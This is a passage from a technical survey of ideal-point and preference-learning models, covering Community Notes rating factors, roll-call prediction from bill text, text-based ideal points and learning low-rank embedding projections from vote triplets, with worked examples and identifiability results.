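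Say μ is 0.4, and there are two camps of equally generous raters (i_u = 0) at +1 and −1. A partisan note with i_n = 0.1 and f_n = 0.4 gets a predicted 0.9 from the first camp and 0.1 from the second. A note with i_n = 0.4 and f_n = 0 gets 0.8 from both. If nine-tenths of the partisan note's raters belong to the first camp, its average rating is 0.82, slightly above the other note's 0.8. X's publication rule uses i_n, which is four times as high for the second note. The fitting procedure penalises large values of i_n five times as heavily as large viewpoint factors, so it attributes support to a shared viewpoint where it can, and a note needs support from both sides to get a high i_n.

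X gives each viewpoint a single number "to avoid overfitting", and it expects to add dimensions as the data grow. Andreou and Sirivianos tested whether one dimension is enough. Their main dataset was 212.9 million ratings of 2.33 million notes by 1.07 million raters, taken from the public release of 14 June 2026. X later replaced that release with a smaller one, so they ran their full comparison on 55.7 million ratings from 5 July. They hid 2% of the ratings and measured the root mean squared error of the predictions, which is the typical size of an error on the scale from 0 to 1.

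| Viewpoint dimensions | Error on hidden ratings |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3771 |
| 1 | 0.3085 |
| 2 | 0.2899 |
| 3 | 0.2892 |

The second dimension helps about a quarter as much as the first, and the third hardly helps at all. On the larger June dataset, the second dimension reduced the error from 0.2936 to 0.2784. The hidden ratings were used to decide when to stop training, which makes all the errors look slightly too small. This could matter for the tiny gain from the third dimension, but hardly for the gain from the second.

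They then randomly shuffled the ratings among the rater-note pairs and fitted two dimensions again. The second dimension no longer improved the predictions but still accounted for half of the variance in the notes' positions, so counting dimensions by their share of the variance would have meant counting one that was only noise.

To test whether a second dimension merely records which topics people like to see corrected, Andreou and Sirivianos removed all notes on COVID and vaccines and on Ukraine and Russia. They estimated the raters' positions from 45.9 million ratings on eight other topics and held those positions fixed. For each removed topic, they then used half of the ratings to place the notes and predicted the other half. For COVID notes, the error was 0.38 with no viewpoint dimensions, 0.33 with one and 0.27 with two. For Ukraine notes, it was 0.38, 0.35 and 0.28. So people's ratings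 of notes on topics such as elections and immigration place them on two dimensions that both help predict how they will rate a note about vaccines.

The meaning of the second dimension is less certain. Andreou and Sirivianos interpret it as trust in institutions, because notes on COVID and Ukraine lie furthest out on it, but they have no direct measure of trust. In the test with removed topics, the second dimension was no more closely related to this supposed trust dimension than to the left-right one. Little of the second dimension seems to come from the curve that linear models produce when people at both ends of a line react alike. Among raters with at least 50 ratings, the square of the first coordinate and the rater's general generosity together account for 9.6% of the variance in the second.

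The second dimension is also related to what X publishes. Among notes that barely divide raters on the first dimension and have at least 100 ratings, X published 71.5% of the fifth closest to neutral on the second dimension and 11.7% of the fifth furthest from it. Adding the second dimension to the model wouldn't get these outlying notes published under X's current rule, because their i_n is low in the two-dimensional fit as well. But with only one dimension, X can't distinguish a note that has strong support at one end of the second dimension from one that people of all views find slightly unhelpful.

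### Predicting votes on a new bill from its text

The tests so far hid single votes on items that had other votes in the table. The first researchers to predict votes on bills with no votes at all were Gerrish and Blei (2011), in *Predicting Legislative Roll Calls from Text*. They kept the one-dimensional linear model but estimated each bill's two parameters from its words:

log-odds of yea = u(w · z) + v · z

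In this formula, u is the legislator's ideal point, and z lists the proportion of the bill's text that belongs to each of 64 topics. Each topic has a weight in w, used to calculate the bill's polarity, and a weight in v, used to calculate its popularity. If the tax topic has a polarity weight of 3 and the defence topic has −1, a bill that is three-quarters about taxes and a quarter about defence has a polarity of 3 × 0.75 − 1 × 0.25 = 2. The topics and weights come from the texts of earlier bills and the votes on them.

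The data covered the 106th to 111th Congresses, with 4,447 bills, 1,269 legislators and about 1.8 million votes. Gerrish and Blei divided the bills of each Congress into six groups and predicted the votes on each group from the other five. The topic model got 89% of the votes right, and a simpler regression on counts of words and phrases got 90%. These results are only 4 and 5 points better than guessing "yea" every time, which is right 85% of the time. In a more realistic test, they used votes from the first months of a Congress to predict those in the next three months, and the two models got 87% and 88% right.

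It isn't obvious why this works, because a bill to raise a tax and a bill to cut it can have almost the same topics, and a model that uses only the topics has to give them almost the same polarity. This is the same problem as the reversed sentence, in an older representation of text.

Gerrish and Blei's second model, from 2012, uses text for something else. It starts from the observation that some legislators depart from their usual position on particular issues. The Republican Ron Paul, for example, consistently opposed military involvement abroad. The model adjusts the ideal point to suit the bill:

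log-odds of yea = (u + s · θ)a + b

Here θ gives the proportion of the bill that concerns each of 74 issues, s contains the legislator's adjustment for each issue, and a and b are the bill's polarity and popularity. If a bill is entirely about finance, the legislator's position on it is u plus their finance adjustment. This model estimates a and b from votes on the bill, so unlike the 2011 model, it can't place a new bill.

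Gerrish and Blei tested it on 1.2 million votes from 1999–2010 by hiding individual votes and averaging the logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to each. For the House of 2009–2010, the average was −0.076, against −0.077 for ordinary ideal points, so the typical probability assigned to the correct vote rose from 92.6% to 92.7%. The gain was tiny but appeared in nearly every Congress, and it depended on the text, since randomly reassigning the issues among the bills made the model worse. The adjustments matter more for unusual legislators. On votes used to fit the model, they raised its accuracy for Ron Paul from 83.8% to 87.9%.

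The closest ancestor of a learned projection is a 2018 model by Kornilova, Argyle and Eidelman, described in *Party Matters* (2018). It represents a bill by an embedding, e, and maps it linearly into the space of the legislators:

p = We + c

log-odds of yea = k₁p₁ℓ₁ + k₂p₂ℓ₂ + … + k₂₅p₂₅ℓ₂₅ + b

The matrix W and the vector c define the map that gives the bill's position, p. The legislator's position is ℓ, and both p and ℓ have 25 coordinates. The k's are weights, and b is a constant. In the simplest version, e is the average of 50-number vectors for the words in a summary of the bill. Training adjusts all the parameters together, including the word vectors, to fit the votes.

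This resembles what Blair and colleagues do with statements, but differs in two important ways. First, the score is a weighted product, as in the linear models of roll calls, so it has no best position that a bill can overshoot. Second, only the bills go through the map. The model learns each legislator's position as a set of free parameters from that person's votes, so a newly elected member has no position until they vote, regardless of what they have written.

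Kornilova and colleagues trained the model on 1,718 bills and 685,091 votes from 2005–2012, leaving out nearly unanimous votes. They tested it on held-out bills from the same years and on bills from the next two Congresses. One version also used the proportions of a bill's sponsors who were Republicans and Democrats. Another used only those proportions, with the same meaningless text for every bill. The table gives the percentage of votes each version predicted correctly.

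| | 2005–2012 | 2013–2014 | 2015–2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always guess yes | 68.3 | 65.9 | 61.1 |
| Text only | 81.1 | 77.6 | 69.8 |
| Sponsors' parties only | 80.9 | 82.3 | 67.1 |
| Text and sponsors' parties | 86.0 | 82.7 | 71.9 |

They conclude that text alone doesn't generalise to new Congresses. The fall in accuracy from 81.1% to 69.8% overstates this, since always guessing "yes" became less accurate too. The text-only model's advantage over that baseline shrank from about 13 points to 12 and then 9. Stronger evidence is that in 2013–2014, a model using only the sponsors' parties beat the text-only model, and adding the text to the sponsors' parties improved accuracy by less than half a point. Using full bills instead of summaries made the text-only model less accurate. It got 57.9% right in 2015–2016, which is less than always guessing "yes".

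Their explanation also helps explain the puzzle about taxes. Around three-quarters of the bills that reach a vote have a sponsor from the majority party. While one party is in control, most tax bills that reach the floor would move policy in that party's direction, so the topic predicts the direction. A model can learn this association without learning how supporters and opponents of a tax express themselves, and the association no longer holds when control changes hands. The same could happen to a projection fitted to statements from a consultation in which nearly everyone who mentioned a topic took the same side.

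### Ideal points without votes

Vafa and colleagues, whose placement of presidential candidates by their tweets came up earlier, removed the votes altogether. Their model predicts how often each word appears in a text:

expected count = Σ θₖ βₖ e^(x ηₖ)

The sum runs over topics. For topic k, θₖ measures how much the text discusses the topic, βₖ how common the word is in neutral writing about it, and ηₖ how partisan the word is in that topic. The author's ideal point is x. If "billionaires" has η = −1 in a topic about the economy, an author with x = −1 uses the word about 2.7 times as often as an author with x = 0 when discussing that topic.

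Vafa and colleagues estimated senators' ideal points for 2015–2017 from speeches and tweets, without telling the model who belonged to which party. The estimates from speeches had a correlation of 0.88 with ideal points from votes, and those from tweets had a correlation of 0.94. But when two parties are far apart, separating them is enough for a high correlation. In the House of 2009–2010, party membership alone had a correlation of 0.92 with ordinary ideal points, according to Gerrish and Blei. The correlations for speeches and tweets are therefore weak evidence that the model orders senators correctly within their parties.

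Word counts and votes can each misplace a senator. Jeff Sessions, a conservative, gave a speech attacking DACA, a programme for immigrants who had arrived as children. The speech moved him towards the centre because liberals use the term "DACA" far more often than conservatives, and the model counts words without distinguishing criticism from praise. Bernie Sanders thought a bill limiting federal surveillance didn't go far enough, so he voted against it. Thirty Republicans also voted against it, almost all of them because they wanted no limits. That vote pulled Sanders to the right in the space fitted to votes, while his speeches put him at the liberal extreme.

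A more recent method can estimate ideal points from votes, text embeddings or images. *The Neural Ideal Point Model*, by Subtil and Gauthier, uses an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input into a few numbers and is trained to reconstruct the input from them. Those numbers serve as the ideal point. On standard datasets, the estimates are almost identical to those of W-NOMINATE and item-response models. This suggests that a flexible network recovers the same space from the same votes, but it doesn't show that either set of estimates is closer to what legislators want.

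### How agendas, parties and voters' choices shape the space

A fitted space can represent only the disagreements that reach a vote. If legislators are deeply divided over fishing but their leaders never schedule a vote on it, the space will have no fishing dimension, however many other votes the analyst collects. Members of Congress introduce close to 20,000 bills in a two-year session, and Kornilova and colleagues note that very few of them receive a vote. Some floor votes are also left out, because Congress takes a roll call only when at least one member wants the votes on record.

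Parties also affect how members vote on the questions that do come up. The issue-adjusted model of Gerrish and Blei improved most on procedural matters, such as when the House should adjourn. On these votes, it placed Democrats further left and Republicans further right than their usual positions. Few people have a liberal or conservative view of adjournment, so members were more likely supporting their leaders' control of the schedule. LegBranch's *Polarization is an output of our process* gives the example of parties competing over patronage. NOMINATE treats votes in such a contest as ideological, just like votes on the size of the welfare state.

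Aldrich and colleagues cite work by Jeffery Jenkins showing that the stable, low-dimensional pattern of voting disappears in the Congress of the Confederacy, which had no strong parties. This supports the idea that parties create much of the order in ordinary roll calls. They might do so by changing members' minds, putting pressure on them or choosing what comes to a vote. Roll-call data aren't enough to tell these explanations apart, and an ideal point fitted to them describes how a person votes under all these influences together.

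Platforms have no party whips, but the most active voters have the greatest effect on the space. On Community Notes, the most active tenth of raters cast 61.5% of the ratings. Users also choose which notes to rate, and Andreou and Sirivianos warn that the positions may reflect an unrepresentative minority. Polis limits this choice because its software selects the next statement, showing some more often than others. Participants still decide when to stop voting, and the map can't show a disagreement that nobody has put into a statement.

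## From votes to a low-rank projection of a sentence encoder

Kornilova and colleagues could place a new bill from its text but needed votes to place a legislator. Participants in a consultation also need positions, and many of them have written something but voted on little. An analyst can therefore apply one linear map, Lᵀ, to the embeddings of both anchors and statements, reducing each from d numbers to r. The two-stage method of fitting L first estimates the statements' positions from the votes, then learns to predict those positions from the embeddings. The direct method adjusts L until distances in the mapped space fit the votes.

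The encoder stays frozen on both routes, so the embeddings are fixed and only L is learned. Sentence-T5-XL outputs 768 numbers, so a rank-20 projection has 15,360 entries.

### Positions first, then a regression

Any of the vote models described earlier can supply the first stage. It gives each statement j a position zⱼ with r coordinates. The second stage looks for the L that minimises

Σⱼ ‖zⱼ − Lᵀψ(xⱼ)‖² + λ‖L‖²

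where ‖L‖² is the sum of the squared entries of L, and λ sets the strength of this penalty. Analysts usually subtract the average position and the average embedding first, so the formula needs no constant. Without the penalty, the regression would have too much freedom. The median Polis conversation in Gelauff's data had 128 statements, while each coordinate has 768 weights. Infinitely many versions of L would then reproduce the positions exactly and still give different positions to a new statement. With the penalty there is one solution:

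L = (ΨᵀΨ + λI)⁻¹ΨᵀZ

Each row of Ψ is a statement's embedding, the matching row of Z is its position, and I is the identity matrix.

Suppose an encoder outputs only two numbers, the first for stance and the second for wording, and three statements have the embeddings (0.6, 0.8), (0.6, −0.8) and (−0.6, 0.8). The votes place the first two statements at 1 on a line and the third at −1. With λ = 0, the regression gives the weights (1.67, 0). The weight on wording is zero because the first two statements share a position even though their wording differs. With λ = 1 and no constant, the weights are (0.83, −0.14), so the penalty shrinks the weight on stance and gives wording a small nonzero weight.

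A vote model based on distances can't determine how the positions are rotated, so two analysts with the same votes may start the regression from different coordinates. Fortunately, this makes no difference to the result. If R is a rotation or reflection and the positions are ZR instead of Z, the formula gives LR instead of L. Every column of LR is a mixture of the columns of L, and the reverse is also true, so both sets of columns span the same subspace. The distances are the same too, because

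(LR)(LR)ᵀ = LRRᵀLᵀ = LLᵀ

This requires a penalty on squared entries with the same λ for every coordinate. A penalty on absolute values, which analysts often choose because it sets many weights to exactly zero, can produce a different subspace after a rotation.

If the positions come from a linear vote model, the votes leave more undetermined, because any invertible matrix A can take the place of R. The columns of LA still span the same subspace, but LAAᵀLᵀ is generally different from LLᵀ. The two-stage route can therefore recover which directions of the embedding matter to voters, but their relative importance depends on a convention.

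In the two-stage route, even people who vote without writing anything help to locate the statements. But a statement with three votes gets a very rough position, and the regression weights it as heavily as a statement with three hundred unless the analyst corrects for this. The route also needs a reasonable number of statements. In three of Blair and colleagues' datasets, about 100 people responded to only five, six or ten statements. Five points span at most four dimensions, and five rows are very little data for a regression with hundreds of weights. The same people wrote hundreds of texts, which the direct route can use.

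### Learning the projection from triplets

Blair and colleagues take the direct route. They score a statement x for a participant with anchor a by

U = −‖Lᵀψ(a) − Lᵀψ(x)‖²

This is the utility from the minimum-wage example, with the projected anchor as the ideal point. The fitting procedure goes as follows:

1. Run the encoder once on every anchor and statement, and scale each embedding to length one.
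2. Divide the participants into a training set, a validation set and a test set.
3. Turn each participant's votes or ratings into triplets.
4. Choose a rank r and a penalty λ, and fill L with small random numbers.
5. Draw a batch of training triplets, calculate the loss, and change L slightly in the direction that lowers it. Repeat until accuracy on the validation triplets stops improving.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 with other ranks and penalties, and keep the combination that does best on the validation triplets.
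7. Measure triplet accuracy on the test participants.

The split has to be by participant because a single vote appears in many triplets. If Ben agrees with two statements and disagrees with two others, his votes form four triplets, and any three of them contain all four votes. Fitting L on three triplets and testing it on the fourth would therefore test it on votes used to fit it.

A participant may also have written several texts. When Blair and colleagues cluster participants, they average the embeddings of each person's texts. Because the map is linear, projecting this average gives the same point as averaging the projections. The size of their datasets suggests that they also combine each person's texts when they form triplets. In one abortion survey, 100 participants wrote 500 texts in total and each rated five statements, which gives at most 1,000 pairs of statements across all participants.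 The survey yields only 846 triplets, so each pair seems to count once per person, not once per text.

Active voters can dominate the fit, since the number of triplets grows with the product of a person's agreements and disagreements. A Polis conversation in Bowling Green gave 1,363,191 triplets from 222 participants, an average of about 6,100 each and 93% of all the triplets in the eleven datasets. Blair and colleagues fit a separate L to each dataset, so Bowling Green can't outweigh the others, but people who vote on hundreds of statements can still outweigh other participants in the same conversation. Drawing an equal number of triplets from each participant would prevent this.

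The loss for one triplet is log(1 + e^(−m)), where m is the margin. It is the negative logarithm of the probability that the Bradley-Terry model assigns to the participant's actual preference. To see how the margin depends on L, write eₚ for the difference between the embeddings of the anchor and the preferred statement, and eₙ for the difference between those of the anchor and the other statement. Then

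m = ‖Lᵀeₙ‖² − ‖Lᵀeₚ‖² = eₙᵀMeₙ − eₚᵀMeₚ

where M = LLᵀ is the metric matrix. The embeddings are known, so each entry of M is multiplied by a known number and the results are added up. The margin is therefore linear in M, although it is quadratic in L.

This makes the problem a logistic regression whose coefficients are the entries of M, with the restrictions that M must never produce a negative squared distance and that its rank may be at most r. Without the rank limit, the loss would be convex in M, so any minimum the algorithm found would be the best one, but the analyst would have to estimate 295,296 separate entries for an encoder that outputs 768 numbers. A rank-20 L has only 15,360 entries. Fitting L doesn't guarantee the best minimum, so it makes sense to fit it from several random starting points. Blair and colleagues use five random seeds.

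The penalty and the rank both limit the number of directions. The sum of the squared entries of L equals the sum of the eigenvalues of M, and penalizing that sum tends to push the small eigenvalues to zero. A model with a high rank and a strong penalty can therefore use only a few directions. Blair and colleagues tried seven ranks from 1 to 100 and chose 20, where accuracy levels off.

The three statements from the regression example show what a gradient step does. Let the anchor be a = (0.6, 0.8), the preferred statement p = (0.6, −0.8) and the other statement n = (−0.6, 0.8). Then eₚ = (0, 1.6) and eₙ = (1.2, 0), and the margin is

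m = 1.44M₁₁ − 2.56M₂₂

Weight on stance raises the margin, and weight on wording lowers it. Leaving out the penalty, a gradient step of size η changes L to

L + 2η(1 − P)(eₙeₙᵀ − eₚeₚᵀ)L

where P is the probability that the model currently gives to the participant's actual preference. A triplet with P close to 1 hardly changes L. Other triplets stretch the space along eₙ, which moves the rejected statement away from the anchor, and squeeze it along eₚ, which brings the preferred statement closer.

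If the rank is 1 and L starts at (0.5, 0.5), the margin is −0.28 and P is 43%. One step with η = 0.1 changes L to about (0.58, 0.35). The margin is now 0.17 and P is 54%, so the order is correct. Further steps on this triplet alone would shrink the weight on wording towards zero and increase the weight on stance without limit. The penalty prevents this unlimited growth, just as it kept Chloe's position from going to infinity. L can't start at zero because every step multiplies the current L, so it would never change.

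### Reading the directions that L keeps

The rotation argument applies to the direct route as well. L and LR give the same M, so the triplets can't tell them apart, and neither can a penalty on squared entries. The individual columns of L therefore have no meaning. Take this map from three numbers to two:

| | First column of L | Second column of L |
|---|---|---|
| Stance on taxes | 2 | 2 |
| Stance on fishing | 1 | −1 |
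| Wording | 0 | 0 |

Each column of L mixes taxes and fishing, but M = LLᵀ is diagonal, with entries 8, 2 and 0. It therefore multiplies squared differences over taxes by 8, those over fishing by 2, and those in wording by 0. Rotating the columns of L by 45 degrees would give each subject its own column without changing M, so the mixing is not evidence that the participants had two complicated ideologies.

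The singular value decomposition L = QΣVᵀ gives this simpler description. The columns of Q are perpendicular unit vectors in the embedding space, and the singular values in Σ measure how much L stretches each direction. V is the arbitrary rotation, which drops out of M = QΣ²Qᵀ. In the example, the singular values are 2.83 and 1.41, the square roots of 8 and 2.

A real direction is a list of 768 weights that nobody can interpret by looking at them. An analyst can interpret the direction by calculating where every statement falls along it and reading the statements at both ends. If the statements at one end mostly call for higher taxes and those at the other mostly call for lower taxes, "tax policy" is a plausible name for the direction.

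Such readings can go wrong in two ways. When two singular values are nearly equal, the votes hardly distinguish the two directions from any rotation of them, so only the plane they span is meaningful. A direction with a large singular value may also matter little, because the statements may barely differ along it. The variance of the projected statements along each direction is a better guide to how much it matters.

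Comparing two fitted projections requires a method that is unaffected by rotation. Blair and colleagues fitted projections to sentence-T5-XL and to a version they had retrained, and calculated the cosines of the 20 angles between the two subspaces. A cosine of 1 means the subspaces share a direction, and 0 means a direction in one is at right angles to everything in the other. Across the eleven datasets, the largest cosine averaged 0.95, the median 0.80 and the smallest 0.17. Most of the kept directions were similar, and a few were almost unrelated. This comparison leaves out the singular values, so it doesn't show whether the unrelated directions have much influence on distances.

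### Why cosine similarity chooses the wrong statement

We can now state exactly how the cosine scores in the legal example went wrong. Write ψ_S for the part of an embedding inside the preference subspace S and ψ_⊥ for the nuisance component. The two parts are at right angles, so the inner product of two embeddings is the sum of the inner products of their parts. For embeddings of length one, the inner product is the cosine, and the cosine margin is

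ψ_S(a)·(ψ_S(p) − ψ_S(n)) + ψ_⊥(a)·(ψ_⊥(p) − ψ_⊥(n))

Blair and colleagues call the first term Δ_S and the second Δ_T, so the cosine margin is Δ_S + Δ_T. If people judge statements by squared distance inside S, the true margin is

‖ψ_S(a) − ψ_S(n)‖² − ‖ψ_S(a) − ψ_S(p)‖² = 2Δ_S + ‖ψ_S(n)‖² − ‖ψ_S(p)‖²

Cosine similarity therefore wrongly adds a nuisance term unrelated to preferences and leaves out a difference between the lengths of the two statements inside S. The factor of 2 doesn't affect the order.

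In the two-number example, stance is the first coordinate. The preference term is 0.6 × (0.6 + 0.6) = 0.72, and the nuisance term is 0.8 × (−0.8 − 0.8) = −1.28. The cosine margin is their sum, −0.56, so cosine similarity ranks the statement with the opposite stance first. If we keep only the first coordinate, both statements have length 0.6, so the length terms cancel and the margin is 2 × 0.72 = 1.44. The Bradley-Terry model then gives a probability of about 0.81 that the participant prefers p.

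The length terms matter when one statement is more extreme than the other. The inner product keeps rising as a statement moves further in the participant's direction, but the ideal-point score falls once the statement passes the participant's position. Suppose a participant at 0.3 on the stance coordinate compares a statement at 0.3 with one at 0.9. The inner products are 0.09 and 0.27, so Δ_S is −0.18 and favours the extreme statement. The length terms add 0.81 − 0.09 = 0.72, so the ideal-point margin is 2Δ_S + 0.72 = 0.36 and favours the statement that matches the participant's view.

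The length terms are the same for every participant, so they can also represent a statement's general popularity. If the embeddings of unpopular statements share a direction, L can keep that direction and make their projections longer. Blair and colleagues suggest that lengths might encode a statement's quality in this way. Because the projected embeddings no longer have length one, ranking them by cosine similarity can give a different order than ranking them by distance.

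Cosine similarity works well when the length terms are small and the nuisance term has the same sign as the preference term. The second condition often holds for ordinary votes, where stance and wording tend to go together, but this is a problem for learning S. Suppose the preferred statement matches the anchor in both stance and wording, and the other statement is at (−0.6, −0.8). A projection that keeps only stance gives the correct order a probability of 81%, but one that keeps only wording gives it 93%, so fitting S to triplets like this would favor wording.

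The decomposition holds for any subspace, so the algebra is no evidence that a small set of directions carries people's stances. The fitting procedure keeps whatever directions help predict the votes, whether or not they reflect stance. Only triplets in which stance and wording point to different statements can separate the two. Choosing the rank and penalty on validation participants from the same conversation doesn't solve this, because the same correlation between stance and wording helps prediction there too. Blair and colleagues suspect that some nuisance directions enter their projections this way.

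### Where the ideal point comes from

So far, the ideal point has been the projection of something the participant wrote. The same distance model can also use an ideal point learned from the participant's choices, either as a free vector or as a mixture of a few positions shared by all participants.

| Source of the ideal point | Numbers to learn per person | Someone who only writes | Someone who only votes |
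|---|---|---|---|
| The person's own text | None | Gets a position | Gets no position |
| A free vector | r | Gets no position | Gets a position |
| A mixture of K prototypes | K − 1 | Gets an average position | Gets a position |

Using a person's own text as the anchor builds in the strong assumption that no statement can score higher for them than that text, because the same map applies to anchors and statements. This is reasonable for someone who has carefully described a view, but less so for Ben, whose comment about rabbits is weak evidence of his opinion of dogs. An analyst could use separate maps for anchors and statements, which might help if anchors are long essays and statements are single sentences, but would double the number of parameters.

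#### A free vector for each person

Xu and Davenport (2020), in *Simultaneous Preference and Metric Learning from Paired Comparisons*, estimate the ideal point and the metric matrix together. They consider one person who chooses between items with known features, such as the price and material of shoes. For items at x₁ and x₂, the difference in squared distance is

x₁ᵀMx₁ − x₂ᵀMx₂ − 2(x₁ − x₂)ᵀMu

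The term that contains only u cancels, as in the other models. But the last term multiplies M by u, and both are unknown, so the margin is no longer linear in the unknowns.

To get around this, Xu and Davenport first suppose they know the exact differences in distance. If M were known too, u would be the solution of an ordinary least-squares problem. Substituting that solution into the formula leaves a condition that is linear in M and doesn't contain u. They then search for an M and a set of distances that nearly satisfy this condition and also agree with the person's choices. This search is a convex problem. Once they have M, they solve for u.

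They can also alternate, using the estimate of u to improve M and the estimate of M to improve u. In simulations with five features and 100 items, alternating helped mainly when the person had made between about 40 and 200 comparisons, and it reduced the error in the ideal point by up to nearly 60%. With fewer comparisons there was too little information, and with more the first estimate was already good.

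Their test on PhD admissions shows that an unconstrained ideal point can take implausible values. They treated the admissions committee as one person who preferred applicants with fellowship offers to other admitted applicants, and any admitted applicant to a rejected one. This gave 3,333 comparisons among 100 applicants. The estimated ideal applicant had a grade average of 4.06 on a four-point scale, but scored only 162.5 out of 170 on the quantitative section of the GRE, an admissions test. Taken literally, this estimate implies that a perfect GRE score would count against an applicant.

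Xu and Davenport expected the ideal to be the maximum on every feature. They point out that many rejected applicants had higher test scores than some fellowship recipients, probably because the committee also considered factors missing from the data. A free vector fitted to votes on statements could go wrong in the same way if people agree or disagree for reasons that the embedding doesn't capture.

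They also prove that the choices determine u completely only if M ignores no direction. A projection to 20 dimensions ignores hundreds of them, so we cannot recover a participant's full 768-number ideal point from the choices. The missing part has no effect on any distance after the projection, so it is enough to learn r numbers per person.

#### Shared prototypes

Five votes are little data for learning 20 numbers about a participant. *PAL* (Chen, Rege and colleagues, 2024) reduces how many numbers must be learned for each person by assuming that people's preferences are mixtures of a few types. PAL is a reward model, meaning that it predicts which of two AI outputs a person would prefer. Developers use such predictions to train language and image models.

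PAL has K prototypes, p₁ to p_K, which everyone shares. Each person i has weights that are at least zero and add up to one, and their ideal point is the weighted average

aᵢ = wᵢ₁p₁ + wᵢ₂p₂ + … + wᵢ_Kp_K

In the distance form of PAL, a smaller value of

‖f(x, c) − f(aᵢ)‖²

means that the person likes output x better as a response to prompt c. Here x and c stand for embeddings from a frozen or trainable model, and f is a learned map. In one set of simulations, f is a single linear layer without a constant. That version is a projection like the one above, except that the ideal points come from prototypes instead of anchors. In the experiments on real data, f is a small neural network with two layers, which can bend the space but has no singular values to read.

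If f is linear and puts one prototype at −1 and another at 1, someone with weights 0.75 and 0.25 is at −0.5. With two prototypes, a single number describes each person, regardless of how many dimensions the space has. But everyone has to lie on the line segment between the prototypes, so nobody can be more extreme than the prototypes.

Training starts from random prototypes and weights. At each step, the algorithm draws a batch of comparisons, calculates the ideal points of the people who made them, and adjusts f, the prototypes and the weights together to reduce the loss. For a new person, it keeps f and the prototypes fixed and learns only the K weights. Before that person has made any comparisons, the average ideal point of the existing users can serve as a first guess.

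The inner-product form lets the ideal depend on the prompt, because someone may want a long answer to one question and a short answer to another. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *PAL*, the published version of the paper, replace each prototype by a function gₖ that turns a prompt into a direction of length one. The score is

f(x)·(wᵢ₁g₁(c) + wᵢ₂g₂(c) + … + wᵢ_Kg_K(c))

Their formula has the opposite sign, but reversing the sign of every gₖ gives this version, in which higher scores are better. Because f(x) has length one, the length terms from the previous section cancel. For any one person and prompt, the inner product therefore ranks outputs in the same order as distance would.

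The two forms still treat people in the middle differently. Suppose two prototypes are exact opposites and someone has a weight of one half on each. The distance form puts this person at the midpoint and predicts that they like moderate outputs best. In the inner-product form, the two directions cancel, every output scores zero, and the person appears indifferent to everything. The inner-product form can avoid this by giving both prototypes a component in a third direction that moderate outputs share, much as a linear vote model needs a second dimension to represent agreement in the middle of a line.

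Prototypes work very well when people belong to a few types. In one test by Chen and colleagues, the dataset assigned most users a preference for longer summaries and a minority a preference for shorter ones. After ten comparisons from each new user, PAL with two prototypes predicted 92% of their other choices.

Real preferences are messier. In *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs*, Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues (2025) tested PAL on users of Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots' answers. The median user in their data supplied seven comparisons. PAL predicted 61% or 57% of the choices correctly, depending on the underlying language model, compared with 50% for guessing. They deliberately made the test difficult by keeping only comparisons on which automated judges disagreed.

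More prototypes can't help if the people in the data hardly disagree. Chen and colleagues found that users disagreed on only 701 of the 12,487 image pairs that several of them had labelled in a widely used training set. On a dataset of human preferences between summaries, PAL was right 59.3% of the time with one prototype, 59.7% with five and 59.5% with ten. Chen and colleagues blame the strict instructions that such datasets give to labellers, who then apply the researchers' criteria instead of their own.

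## How many votes and texts determine the projection

A rank-20 projection of a 768-number embedding has 15,360 entries but only 15,170 free parameters, because rotating the 20 output coordinates changes no distance and a rotation in 20 dimensions takes 20 × 19/2 = 190 numbers to describe. A consultation in which 332 people cast 32 votes each, close to the medians for Polis, produces 10,624 votes. Whether those votes can determine the projection depends on what else the analyst must estimate from them, and especially on whether the analyst already knows the participants' ideal points.

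### Exact comparisons with unknown ideal points

When the metric matrix M and a person's ideal point u are both unknown, the formula for a comparison multiplies one by the other. Xu and Davenport got around this by eliminating u. Canal, Mason and colleagues (2022), in *One for All*, instead treat the product as a single unknown, v = −2Mu. The squared distance from the person to statement x₁, minus the squared distance to x₂, is then

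x₁ᵀMx₁ − x₂ᵀMx₂ + (x₁ − x₂)ᵀv

The embeddings x₁ and x₂ are known, so the difference is linear in the entries of M and v. If people could report the difference as an exact number, each comparison would give one linear equation. Nobody can do that, and a vote carries less information than the exact number, so votes can't determine anything that exact comparisons would leave undetermined.

A symmetric metric with d rows has D = d(d + 1)/2 separate entries, and each of K people adds a v with d entries, so the analyst needs at least D + dK exact comparisons. For an encoder that outputs 768 numbers, D is 295,296, and a group of 332 people would have to make 550,272 comparisons, or about 1,657 each. A larger group divides the D comparisons for the metric among more people, but the average never falls below 768 per person, because only a person's own comparisons provide information about their v.

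These comparisons must also be independent. If we know how much closer Ana is to A than to B, and how much closer she is to B than to C, we can add the two to find how much closer she is to A than to C. Someone who has rated m statements can therefore supply at most m − 1 independent comparisons. A person with 20 agreements and 20 disagreements yields 400 triplets, but at most 39 of them are independent. To supply 768 independent comparisons, a person would have to rate at least 769 statements.

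The group as a whole needs at least D + d + 1 different statements, which is 296,065 for this encoder. Each statement enters the formula as a point in D + d dimensions, given by its d coordinates and the D products of those coordinates. Comparisons use only the differences between these points, and n points have at most n − 1 independent differences. The eleven datasets of Blair and colleagues contain 3,958 statements in total.

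Canal and colleagues prove that these minimum numbers can be enough. They construct a schedule of exactly D + dK comparisons among D + d + 1 statements that determines M and every v with probability one if the statements' features come from a continuous distribution over the whole space. They also give an example of a schedule that meets all the minimum counts but leaves more than one solution. For a single person, though, randomly chosen pairs do about as well as a designed schedule, and they conjecture that the same holds for groups.

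Blair and colleagues use embeddings of length one, which don't meet the condition about the distribution because they all lie on a sphere. For these embeddings xᵀx is always 1, so adding a multiple of the identity matrix to M changes the first two terms of the formula by the same amount, and the changes cancel. If the ideal points also move so that v stays the same, no comparison changes, so even an unlimited number of exact comparisons would not determine M. A rank limit of 20 removes this particular ambiguity, because adding a positive multiple of the identity to M always gives a matrix of full rank.

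### When each person makes few comparisons

Few participants will ever rate 769 statements, and adding more participants generally can't make up for this, even though they all share one metric. *Metric Learning from Limited Pairwise Preference Comparisons* (Wang, So and Vinayak, 2024) proves that if each person makes at most d exact comparisons between statements in general position, every full-rank metric fits all the answers perfectly, even with infinitely many people. General position means that the differences between compared statements are linearly independent unless the pairs form a closed loop, as A–B, B–C and A–C do. Almost every finite set of points meets this condition.

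If the analyst puts any wrong metric into the formula, the first two terms become known numbers, and each of a person's comparisons becomes a linear equation for v. A system of at most d independent linear equations in d unknowns always has a solution, so the analyst can always find an ideal point that makes the wrong metric fit. Each additional person adds equations but also d new unknowns.

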